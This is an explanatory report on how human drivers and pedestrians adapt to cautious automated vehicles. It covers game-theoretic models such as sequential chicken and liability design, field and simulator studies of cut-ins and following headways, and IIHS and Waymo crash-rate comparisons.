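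That advantage of labels depends on people keeping separate habits for automated and human-driven cars. Suppose a pedestrian who is used to automated cars absent-mindedly steps out in front of one human-driven car in 20. Over 100,000 meetings with human drivers, that means 5,000 mistakes and 10 collisions, where there were none before. The automated cars would not be involved in these collisions or appear in the reports of them. This spillover is perhaps the most worrying of the predicted responses to cautious vehicles, because a company could cause it without seeing it in its own crash record.

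### Sequential chicken

Real pedestrians and drivers watch each other approach, and either can give way at any moment, rather than making a single decision. Charles Fox and colleagues modelled this in 2018 as "sequential chicken", which Soni and Fox (2026) describe in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*.

The model divides each player's path to the crossing point into boxes, and time into turns. On every turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to move one box or two. If one goes slowly while the other goes fast, the fast one passes first. If both do the same, they are still on course to collide and must choose again, closer together. With the car y boxes away and the pedestrian x boxes away, the value of the position is the value of a small game with four possible next positions:

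| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | y − 1, x − 1 | y − 1, x − 2 |
| **Car fast** | y − 2, x − 1 | y − 2, x − 2 |

A computer solves these games by working backwards from the crossing point. The model measures everything in seconds, so the penalty for a collision is the number of seconds a player would give up to avoid one.

A simplified version can be solved by hand. Suppose that giving way costs 1 second, a collision costs each player U seconds, and every tied turn brings them one step closer. Let W be the cost each player expects if the present turn ends in a tie. Neither can afford to be predictable, and the balance comes when each gives way with probability

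p = (W − 1)/(2W − 1)

On the last turn W equals U, and for each turn before that it becomes W²/(2W − 1). If U is 100 seconds, each player has a 7% chance of yielding eight turns before the last, 42% five turns before it, and almost 50% on the last turn. In Fox's full model, too, players become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will.

If the players start far enough apart, that chance is 1/(2U − 1) in the simplified version, or 1 in 199 for a penalty of 100 seconds and about 1 in 2 million for a penalty of a million seconds. A threat can therefore work even if the car almost never carries it out. A car that never risks contact can't make this threat, so it loses a second every time it meets a pedestrian who knows this.

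But the car gains little by making the threat. It now gives way about half the time, which saves it half a second on average, but the added collision risk is equivalent to losing about half a second, so the two cancel out. The pedestrian, who used to lose nothing, now loses a second on average. A designer would need another reason to choose this strategy, such as the traffic held up behind the car.

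Soni and Fox suggest that the penalty could be invading people's personal space instead of hitting them, since people dislike a vehicle coming very close even if it doesn't touch them. If that feels as bad as losing 3 seconds, the two players in the simplified version end up too close in one meeting out of five. A small penalty can restore the balance because the car can impose it often without hurting anyone.

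In a test of the model, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle with a safety operator on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take small steps to match its slow pace. Participants became more likely to yield between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, much as the model predicts. A penalty of 3 seconds best fitted their behaviour.

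Three seconds is too low a value for avoiding a real car crash. Participants may have been protecting their personal space, or they may have trusted the operator to stop, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. After three emergency stops, the people involved admitted to testing the operator. A vehicle can come within arm's length of someone harmlessly at 0.2 m/s but not at 40 km/h, so the idea suits delivery robots in pedestrian areas much better than it suits taxis.

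### Liability and careless drivers

Human drivers may also take less care around more cautious vehicles. Di, Chen and Talley (2019) model this as a game in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. A lawmaker sets the rule for dividing crash costs, a manufacturer decides how good its cars' sensors will be, and human drivers then decide how much care to take. Each driver weighs the effort of being careful against their share of the expected cost of a crash.

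In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a crash when a human driver meets an automated car is 1/(10c_A + 10c_H + 1), where c_A and c_H are the care taken by the car and the driver. (The resulting chances are far too high for real traffic, but only the pattern matters here.) If both care levels are 0.5, the chance is 9.1%, and a driver who raises theirs to 0.6 cuts it by about 0.76 percentage points. If the car's care level is 1.5, the same increase by the driver cuts the chance by only 0.22 points. The safer car makes the driver's care less useful, so the driver takes less care, which economists call moral hazard.

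In the main simulation, people take less care around automated cars than around each other, and even less as the automated share of traffic grows to about 70%. Total crashes still fall, because the automated cars' extra care more than makes up for this. This is partial compensation again, but the result follows from values Di and colleagues chose, not from observed driving.

The law can push back by making careless drivers pay more. The human driver's share of the cost is

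(k/c_H) / (k/c_H + 1/c_A)

where k is how strict the standard for people is compared with the standard for automated cars. Suppose the driver's care level is 1 and the car's is 2. With equal standards (k = 1), the driver pays 67% of the cost. At k = 5 the driver pays 91%, and at k = 0.2 only 29%. A bigger share gives the driver more reason to be careful, and in the simulation human care is indeed higher when k is 5.

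Di and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that well-designed liability rules can prevent moral hazard. Their best rule minimises the total cost to society, including both the cost of crashes and the cost of taking care. When more than half of traffic is automated, that rule is stricter with automated vehicles than with human drivers, and human drivers' care drops further than it would under equal standards. When less than half is automated, the rule is stricter with human drivers, yet total crashes are slightly higher than under equal standards. A lawmaker who mainly wanted fewer crashes might choose a different rule.

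The model also assumes that drivers always know which cars are automated and stay just as careful around other human drivers, which rules out spillover. That assumption matters most in the early years. If 5% of cars are automated and cars meet at random, about 90% of meetings are between two human drivers. Suppose automated cars halve the crash chance in every meeting that involves them. Total crashes would then fall by about 5%, but a 5.4% rise in crashes between human drivers would cancel that gain.

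### Why the predictions may be too strong

These games assume that people calculate and that the cars always stop. The second assumption is already doubtful, since some Waymos did not stop for Fowler at his crosswalk even before the company made them more assertive. No car can always stop in time. At 40 km/h, an automated car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs nearly 14 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who trusts it to stop but misjudges its distance can still be hit.

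Pedestrians may also be unsure whether a car is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that this doubt may lead people to wait until they are sure a car has seen them. The caveat is weaker for today's robotaxis, which are easy to recognise by their roof sensors. Human drivers already cut in closer in front of Waymos than in front of each other. The caveat could become important if automated cars come to look like other cars.

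Custom also affects how pedestrians behave. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and dash. Both groups face the same cars, but the residents know how local drivers behave. Many people also wait for a signal because that is the rule, or because they don't want to hold anyone up. Customs like these would probably slow the change the games predict, but they might not stop it. The Roman residents presumably learned their habits from how drivers treated them, and pedestrians would learn new habits from automated cars.

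Some of the behavior the games predict isn't a problem. A pedestrian at a marked crosswalk without a signal usually has priority already. If automated cars let pedestrians use that priority without fear, the street is working as lawmakers intended, and they have already accepted the delay to cars. The harder case is someone who crosses against a signal because the car will stop.

### Restoring the balance without a threat

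A car that occasionally drove at people to keep its right of way would be hard to defend, and the threat would fail with anyone who didn't notice it. According to Soni and Fox, the car wins more often when the model allows for players of different strengths, because the pedestrian is easier to hurt and the stronger player is less likely to yield. But *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that a car that saw a pedestrian and still hit them would create enormous legal problems for the industry. No sensible company would carry out such a threat, and pedestrians would eventually work that out. They would also work out that a car rolling forwards while still able to stop was bluffing.

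*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, considers four other responses: accepting the delays, fining people, separating cars from everyone else, and shaming people who take advantage of the cars. Fines would have to be large. In the worked example with only automated cars, the expected fine must exceed the 10 units gained by crossing. If police caught one offender in 200, each fine would have to be above 2,000 units, a fifth of the loss from being hit. But California and Denver decriminalised jaywalking in 2023, and New York City did so in 2024. The cars' own cameras could catch far more people, but only through a level of surveillance that, in the article's view, no Western city would accept.

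The author prefers to rely on shame, as happened with smoking in restaurants, and suggests that a remote worker could use a loudspeaker to tell offenders to step away. This is cheap and hurts nobody. But smoking also became illegal in many of those restaurants, and a stranger who will never see the passengers again may not mind being told off.

Separation avoids the contest, but it takes space that cities rarely have and may not reduce crashes. When Di and colleagues gave automated cars their own lanes, total crashes were higher than in mixed traffic until about 60% of cars were automated. The manufacturer bought cheaper sensors because its cars no longer met human drivers. A regulator could prevent that by setting a minimum standard.

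Frequent crossings with short waits would give people less reason to step into the road elsewhere. Lower speeds on busy shopping streets would make the mistakes that still happen less dangerous, whether a person or a computer is driving. At 15 km/h, the automated car described above stops in under 3 metres. A human driver who takes a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 6 metres, compared with 27 at 40 km/h. The shorter distance gives some protection to a pedestrian who forgets that a person is driving.

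## Measuring how drivers and pedestrians behave around automated vehicles

The game models predict that people will leave automated cars less room and step out in front of them more often. Researchers have looked for this on public roads, in simulators and in the recordings that automated cars make of surrounding traffic. There is some evidence that drivers merge and cut in closer in front of these cars. It is less clear whether they also follow more closely, and there is very little evidence on pedestrians. Most of the people studied had encountered few or no automated cars.

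### A Cadillac marked "self-driving"

In 2019, researchers took a Cadillac on 48 trips on Maryland highways to see how other drivers would treat it. It looked ordinary on 16 trips. On the other 32, it had "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" written on its sides and rear, a pod of equipment on its roof, and an illuminated sign that read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) reported the results for NHTSA in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*.

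On half the trips, the Cadillac's driver kept both hands out of sight, never exceeded the speed limit, and used Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. On the rest, the driver kept both hands in view, went up to 5 mph over the limit to match the traffic, and let the speed vary a little. The car mostly stayed in the right-hand lane. A second researcher sat behind tinted glass and watched the drivers who passed on the left, while sensors measured the gaps to the cars ahead and behind.

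The observer recorded 3,758 drivers, of whom 2,558 passed the marked car and 1,200 the unmarked one. The totals in the table differ between rows because each behaviour involves a different set of drivers.

| Behaviour of nearby drivers | Unmarked car | Marked car | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at it for over 2 seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 758 of 2,558 (29.6%) | Yes |
| Looked surprised | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 137 of 2,558 (5.4%) | Yes |
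| Moved a lane further away | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 128 of 2,686 (4.8%) | Yes |
| Tailgated it | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 177 of 1,448 (12.2%) | No |
| Cut in front of it | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 117 of 869 (13.5%) | No |

Tailgating meant following less than a second behind the Cadillac for at least 20 seconds, and cutting in meant entering its lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of it.

The marked car distracted passing drivers. They were ten times as likely to stare at it for more than two seconds as they were with the unmarked car. A car at 60 mph covers 54 metres in two seconds, and earlier research has linked glances that long to a higher risk of crashing. People in 28 passing cars appeared to take photos or videos of the marked car. Drivers also took longer to pass it, averaging between 5.5 and 6.0 seconds, compared with about 4.5 for the unmarked car. They were almost twice as likely to move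 a lane further away from it. Presumably some drivers were curious and others were wary.

The experiment found no sign that drivers bullied the marked car, but it could have missed a fairly large effect. By a rough calculation from the counts, cut-ins in front of the marked car could have been anywhere from 2 percentage points less common to 5 points more common, which rules out a doubling but not an increase of nearly half.

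Drivers tailgated the marked car less often when its sign read "Automation ON" (72 of 705, or 10.2%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (105 of 743, or 14.1%). Jenness and colleagues take this as evidence that people responded to the sign's meaning, since the car looked almost identical both times. But the rate for the unmarked car was 11.1%, between the two, so the "OFF" sign may have encouraged tailgating as much as the "ON" sign discouraged it. The difference may also be due to chance, which would produce one that large about once in 45 tests, and the team ran more than two dozen.

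The experiment also gives a little evidence on whether cars that obey the speed limit provoke other drivers. Drivers tailgated the Cadillac about as often when it kept strictly to the limit (11.6%) as when it went with the traffic (12.2%), though they changed lanes beside it more often when it kept to the limit. These results are reassuring, but a slow car in the right-hand lane of a highway is easy to pass. Drivers might react differently to the same car on a single-lane road.

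The observer knew whether the car carried signs, which could have influenced the counts of stares and surprised faces, but not the counts of tailgating and cut-ins, which came from the sensors. A bigger problem is that the vast majority of these drivers had probably never encountered an automated car, according to the team. Nobody was testing them in the area in 2019. The team made all their observations on highways, in daylight and good weather, outside rush hour. The Cadillac also never did anything especially cautious, such as hesitating or giving way when it didn't have to. The experiment therefore tested how people react to a label, and is weak evidence of how they would treat a car that they had learned would always yield.

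### Less room in front

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, found that drivers left less room in front of a car they believed was automated. They tested 18 men on a quiet 3 km road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. A professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius at the same speeds in every run. In some runs, the Prius had a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel.

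Each participant waited in his own car at the edge of the road as the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Then he followed the Prius for about a kilometre, until it slowed down and he could overtake. Each man did this ten times, six of them with the supposedly automated car.

The men accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the Prius when it looked automated. Before the last three of these runs, about half of the men read that the car avoided risks and accurately predicted what others would do. The smallest gap they would accept fell from an average of 8.82 seconds to 7.59, a difference of about 14 metres at that speed. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. The men who read the favourable description also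 pulled in closer after overtaking, 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius, compared with 1.7 seconds when participants had read nothing about it.

When following the Prius, the men behaved much the same whether it looked automated or not. Half kept a longer headway behind the supposed automated car and half kept a shorter one. Soni and colleagues attribute the contrast to who has to keep the distance. A driver who pulls out or merges in front of an automated car can rely on it to brake, but a driver who follows it has to do the braking. This good explanation suggests that designers should worry most about people merging and cutting in.

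The experiment is weak evidence of the size of the effect. Lowering a hand carried no risk, and none of the men actually pulled out into the gap he had indicated. They were all experienced drivers, mostly with a background in science or technology. They also knew which car was supposed to be automated, and the favourable description strongly implied that it was safe to pull out. Some said they felt safe because a person in the Prius could take over, which would not be true of a driverless taxi.

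Simulator studies have had mixed results on whether drivers behave differently when they know a car is automated. Soni and colleagues cite a German experiment by Trende and colleagues, in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to take a gap at an intersection when the approaching car was automated. They also cite an experiment in which Fuest and colleagues marked the automated cars and found no difference in how people drove. Drivers may take advantage of an automated car mainly when they are in a hurry, which would fit the "extra motives" that push people past their usual comfort boundary.

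### What Waymo's recordings show about lane changes

The Waymo recordings come from ordinary traffic, not an experiment, and they partly agree with the Dutch test. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cut in about 2 metres closer in front of a Waymo than in front of a human driver. But the tightest cut-ins, with less than 5 metres to spare, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1%) than in front of human drivers (14.4%).

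Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were also going faster relative to the car behind them, by a median of 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues see this as a sign that the drivers expected the Waymo to make room. But a driver who is pulling away needs less room. At these median values, the gap in front of the Waymo would grow to match the gap in front of the human driver after about 2.3 seconds. In 91% of the Waymo cases, the gap was not closing when the other car entered the lane. The researchers acknowledge that part of the difference may arise because Waymos tend to leave more space ahead.

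The Dutch test, which they cite as also finding shorter following headways, found them only just after overtaking, when the automated car was behind.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same collection of recordings and found friendlier behaviour. An algorithm sorted the drivers in 7,636 lane changes into two groups, which they labelled cooperative and defective. For the driver changing lanes, it used ten measures, such as how long the manoeuvre took, how sharply the car crossed the line and how hard it accelerated. By their counts, people changing lanes were cooperative 61% of the time in front of a Waymo and 57% in front of another human driver.

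These two findings are compatible because the ten measures did not include the size of the gap, and a driver can cut in smoothly but still end up close. When a Waymo changed lanes, the driver behind was labeled "cooperative" 32% of the time, compared with 25% when a person changed lanes. But the cooperative group braked harder, with peak deceleration averaging nearly 3 m/s², and some of those drivers may have braked because they had no choice.

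Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver stood to gain or lose in each lane change, to see what kind of game the drivers were playing. Fewer than 1% of the lane changes were games of chicken from either driver's point of view. In most cases there was no conflict between what was good for one driver and what was good for both. This is some evidence against using chicken to predict how people will merge, although the estimates come from a model fitted to the same behaviour. The team stress that their contribution is the method, because the recordings contain inaccuracies.

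The recordings are also old. Waymo researchers described them in a 2021 paper, about four years before the company's cars became "confidently assertive". Most of the drivers recorded had probably encountered few automated cars. If people have since learned to take advantage of them, or have learned that newer Waymos drive more assertively, these studies would not show it.

### Following a steadier car

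If people follow automated cars more closely, they have less time to react when one brakes. Two small experiments suggest different reasons why people might follow them more closely.

In 2019, Rahmati and colleagues had nine American drivers follow a car that sometimes reproduced the speeds of a human driver and sometimes those of an automated one. The participants kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind the automated speed pattern. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) cites a later analysis of the same data, which found that the drivers' speed was 19% less volatile and their acceleration 24% less volatile when they followed the automated pattern. Their opinions of automation can't explain these differences, because they could not tell from the car's appearance which pattern they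 were following.

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues tested how ten drivers in China behaved around a car that was sometimes recognisable as automated. When it was, drivers who believed in the technology followed it more closely, sceptics kept further back, and people with no strong opinion drove as usual. Nobody changed their driving when the car was not recognisable. Attitudes seem to matter, so the average effect in a city would depend on how many believers and sceptics it has, and could change as sceptics get used to the cars.

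Nineteen drivers are far too few to settle the question. In a driving simulator, Reddy and colleagues varied both the lead car's appearance and its driving style, making each either automated or ordinary. Participants kept shorter headways behind automated cars and stopped closer to them.

In other simulator studies reviewed by the same team, participants could not recognise the automated cars, and the results were mixed. In one, drivers surrounded by automated cars increased their average headway from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main highway but cut it from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds near the on-ramps. In another, the median headway was 2.09 seconds with no automated cars, 1.70 when they made up half the traffic and 1.35 when they made up all of it. The automated cars in that study kept short headways, so people may have been copying them. If so, automated cars that leave large gaps could lead human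 drivers to leave more room too, which would be the opposite of risk compensation.

Studies of real traffic have mostly found that drivers keep shorter headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. According to Chung and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used recordings from Lyft's automated cars and NGSIM, an older American traffic dataset, and found that headways behind the automated cars were shorter and varied less. In Waymo's data, Wen and colleagues found an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers, a difference of about 2 metres at 50 km/h.

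In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that differences like this need not mean that people treat automated cars differently. They used Lyft's recordings to test three other explanations and found that all three contributed.

One possible explanation for the difference in Waymo's data is that the recordings cover different mixes of driving conditions. Suppose headways average 1.8 seconds in steady traffic and 2.6 seconds when cars are pulling away from a light. If 80% of the recordings behind automated cars come from steady traffic, but only 60% of those behind human drivers do, the averages will be 1.96 seconds behind automated cars and 2.12 seconds behind human drivers. That 0.16-second difference is about as large as the one in Waymo's data, even though people follow both kinds of car in the same way.

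The other explanations concern the car in front. Automated cars differ less from one another in how they drive than human drivers do, and each one also tends to drive more steadily. A driver can easily settle into a short headway behind a car that rarely speeds up or slows down abruptly. This is a change in behaviour, but the same person would react that way to a very smooth human driver. That fits the results of Rahmati's experiment, where people followed the steadier pattern more closely without knowing what had produced it.

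A change in traffic can look like a change in how people drive. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the share of following time that drivers spent less than a second behind the vehicle ahead fell from 13.9% to 7.7% as automated trucks became more common. Drivers were following trucks more often, and people keep further back from trucks than from cars. They spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at gaps of less than 1.5 seconds, but only 13.2% of their time behind trucks, and neither figure changed significantly as the number of automated trucks rose. At those rates, a driver whose share of following time behind trucks rose from 20% to 60% would go from spending 25% of following time at gaps under 1.5 seconds to 19%, without any change in habits.

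For *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) pooled recordings from several projects and cut them into four-second pieces. About 2.7 million showed a person following an automated car, and 3.5 million showed a person following a human-driven car. When they fitted a standard car-following model to each piece, most of the model's fitted values depended mainly on whether the follower was a person or a machine. The minimum gap was an exception, and it tended to be small when people followed automated cars.

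But Lyu and colleagues warn that such differences partly reflect where each set was recorded. One source covers highways and another city streets, where people drive differently. The recorded pieces also overlap, so millions of them come from far fewer drivers. A study that compared the same drivers on the same roads would be more convincing, even with a thousandth of the data.

A driver who follows 2 metres closer has less room to stop, and what a company should do about it depends on why people follow closely. If they do it because they trust automation, making the cars less conspicuous might help. If they do it because the car ahead is steady, its appearance makes no difference, and the company should concentrate on keeping its braking as gentle and predictable as the rest of its driving. The evidence suggests that steadiness is a large part of the reason. Making the cars jerkier to keep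 people back would be a mistake, since sudden braking is what a close follower is least able to handle.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Much of the research on people outside cars relies on what they say they would do. Soni and colleagues describe two Dutch experiments with cyclists. In one, which used photographs, favourable information made cyclists trust automated cars more. In the other, cyclists watched animated videos of intersections where they had right of way, and said more often that they would yield to an automated car if they had read something unfavourable about it. Like the Dutch driving test, both results suggest that people's expectations affect how much room they demand. But cyclists who say they would yield when watching a video may act differently when riding.

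Researchers do not agree on whether pedestrians and cyclists behave differently when they can recognise an automated car. The crossing game predicts that they will, and much of the case for or against labelling the cars depends on whether that prediction is correct.

The test of sequential chicken by Soni and Fox is one of the few in which people walked in front of a moving automated vehicle. One in every 180 crossings involved an emergency stop in which someone was testing the operator. This shows that some people will test how an automated vehicle responds when they get in its way, but the vehicle moved too slowly for the test to show how many would do so with a full-sized car in traffic.

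Evidence from the street is mostly anecdotal. The Waymo that sat through a green light while people kept crossing in front of it illustrates what the game predicts, but it is a single incident, and people also walk in front of human drivers who look unlikely to move. Geoffrey Fowler's count of Waymos that failed to stop at his crosswalk doesn't measure how pedestrians behaved.

Comparing how pedestrians behave around robotaxis and human-driven cars would not be hard. Researchers could film one busy crossing and, each time a car approached a waiting pedestrian, record the type of car and whether the pedestrian stepped out before it had clearly begun to slow. If 5% of pedestrians stepped out in front of human-driven cars and 10% in front of robotaxis, about 430 encounters of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. At ten robotaxi encounters an hour, that would take about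 43 hours of video. Some parts of San Francisco must by now have enough Waymos for this, and repeating the count each year would show whether pedestrians were becoming bolder.

### People who block robotaxis

People have obstructed automated cars on purpose since the early trials. By late 2018, police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded at least 21 cases of people harassing Waymo's test vans or the employees inside them, some by throwing rocks. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In September 2024, a woman in the same city filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car waited.

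Only the first of these is a count, and it is hard to interpret because police records leave out unreported incidents and don't include the number of trips that passed without trouble. The other two are well-documented incidents, but they can't show how common such behaviour is. Videos of people tormenting a robotaxi also spread widely, while videos of uneventful encounters, such as a pedestrian waiting for one to pass, are rarely posted.

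These cases are also poor evidence that pedestrians will exploit cautious cars to save time. The activists were protesting against the taxis. The two men were harassing a passenger, which lost them time. Their behaviour depended on the car's caution, since few people would stand in front of a driver who might lose patience, but a small penalty for stepping out would not have deterred them. A company needs other remedies for such cases, such as a remote worker who can speak to the people outside and call the police.

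The harassment does strengthen one part of the case for more assertive driving, because anyone willing to stand in front of a car that will never move towards a person can trap its passenger. But the car could reverse or steer around the person when there is room, which doesn't require it to accept smaller margins in ordinary traffic.

### Following the same people as fleets grow

None of these studies follows the same people over months or years as automated cars become common in their city. People would need repeated experience to learn to take advantage of a cautious car or to stop paying attention to it, but the Dutch participants met the supposed automated car six times in one session, and most of the Maryland drivers saw the Cadillac for a few seconds. Someone who lives in San Francisco may meet more Waymos in a week than any of them met in the whole experiment.

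Comparing one year's traffic with another's would help, but it can mislead if some people avoid automated cars. Suppose half of all drivers are wary and leave 12 metres when they cut in, while the other half are bold and leave 8, so the average gap is 10 metres. If two in five of the wary drivers then keep away from automated cars, as some drivers in Maryland did by moving a lane over, the average gap in front of those cars falls to 9.5 metres even though nobody has become bolder. If the wary drivers later lose their fear and return, the average gap will grow even if every driver leaves slightly less room than before.

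Researchers could recruit drivers in a city before robotaxis arrive and fit their cars with cameras and distance sensors. They would record how each person follows, merges and yields for several years, and do the same in a similar city without robotaxis. They should also measure how these people treat other human drivers, because a habit learned around automated cars may do most of its harm around human drivers. Waymo already records very many encounters, but its sensors capture only what people do near a Waymo.

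## Reading crash records from roads with both kinds of vehicle

Crash records show that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. They can also show whether anybody gets hurt, which studies of following distances and cut-ins can't. The records are far less useful for judging other companies' cars or any effect of Waymo's more assertive driving.

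### Making the comparison fair

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Few human drivers would tell the police about that. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) deals with this difference in reporting. It is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

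From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 83% higher, but it includes crashes that a human driver might not have reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues read each Waymo report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They thought 25 of the 372 crashes clearly met this test and another 39 might have. Counting both groups gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. Counting only the clear cases gives a rate 88% below it.

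The researchers included the doubtful cases to be cautious, but their suggestion that the count may be too high is questionable. Across all companies, they counted 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. The federal reports mention some police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones, or about 180 crashes in total. Raising Waymo's count by the same proportion would still leave its crash rate 64% below the human rate.

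Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should, including about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues designed the "reasonable person" test to allow for this too, by asking whether somebody would have reported the crash rather than whether the law required it. Waymo, which publishes its own comparison on a regularly updated web page, instead increases the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. This adjustment favours Waymo slightly. Without it, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

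A comparison must also count the same thing on both sides. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed cars. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would understate the human rate by about 40%. Both Waymo and IIHS count crashed vehicles.

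Matching the roads is harder. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time, but the area they used for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably does more of its driving on slow streets, where collisions tend to be less severe. Waymo's own method weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. This matches location better, but the method can't adjust for the time of day.

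### Crashes and injuries per mile

The table shows some of the IIHS results. A rate ratio below 1 means Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, and the interval in brackets is the range of ratios reasonably consistent with the data.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
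| With a known injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. The reduction may be smaller in San Francisco because Waymo was driving in the dense city, while many of the human drivers in the comparison were in easier places nearby.

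Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Both rates are about two and a half times the equivalent IIHS rates, because Waymo includes minor injuries that IIHS thought people wouldn't report and adjusts the human rate upwards. The two teams made quite different choices but found almost identical reductions (82% and 81%), which is good evidence that neither set of choices produced the result. Even an unfair comparison of Waymo's higher rate for its own cars with IIHS's lower rate for human drivers gives a reduction of 55%.

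The larger dataset also resolves some questions that IIHS could not. In it, Waymo's cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65, so the cyclist ratio of 1.19 in the table was probably due to chance.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Its percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. They also implied three in September 2025, so Waymo has added none in the 144 million miles since. Human drivers would have had about 28 over that distance. Some of Waymo's serious crashes may be missing, because it counts an injury as serious only if a police report does, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that ran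 into a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, yet the number of serious crashes implied for Phoenix did not rise. If five such crashes were missing, the reduction would still be 86%.

Insurance claims are another check. Waymo's page summarises studies that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of its advantage. But these are liability claims, which people make against whoever they blame, so a car that was often hit from behind could still have an excellent claims record.

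### Empty cars

A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty, and 19% of those were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the occupied ones.

Suppose the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars. There would have been about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. The same proportional increase would raise the injury rate ratio from 0.19 to about 0.26. So empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

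Airbag deployments are a simpler check because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car. Waymo's page shows 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the same as its reduction in injury crashes. Putting fewer people in danger is also a real benefit, though a smaller one if the empty trips add traffic.

### Why rear-end crashes make up half of what remains

A cautious car might brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it to, so critics of cautious driving often point to how many of Waymo's crashes are rear-end. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes through June 2026, 88 were rear-end, or about half. For human drivers, the share would be about 17%.

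Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is still 48% lower than that of human drivers, who would have had about 169 such crashes over the same miles. Its rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96% lower, with 15 where human drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear crashes make up a larger share of Waymo's total mainly because other crashes have fallen much further.

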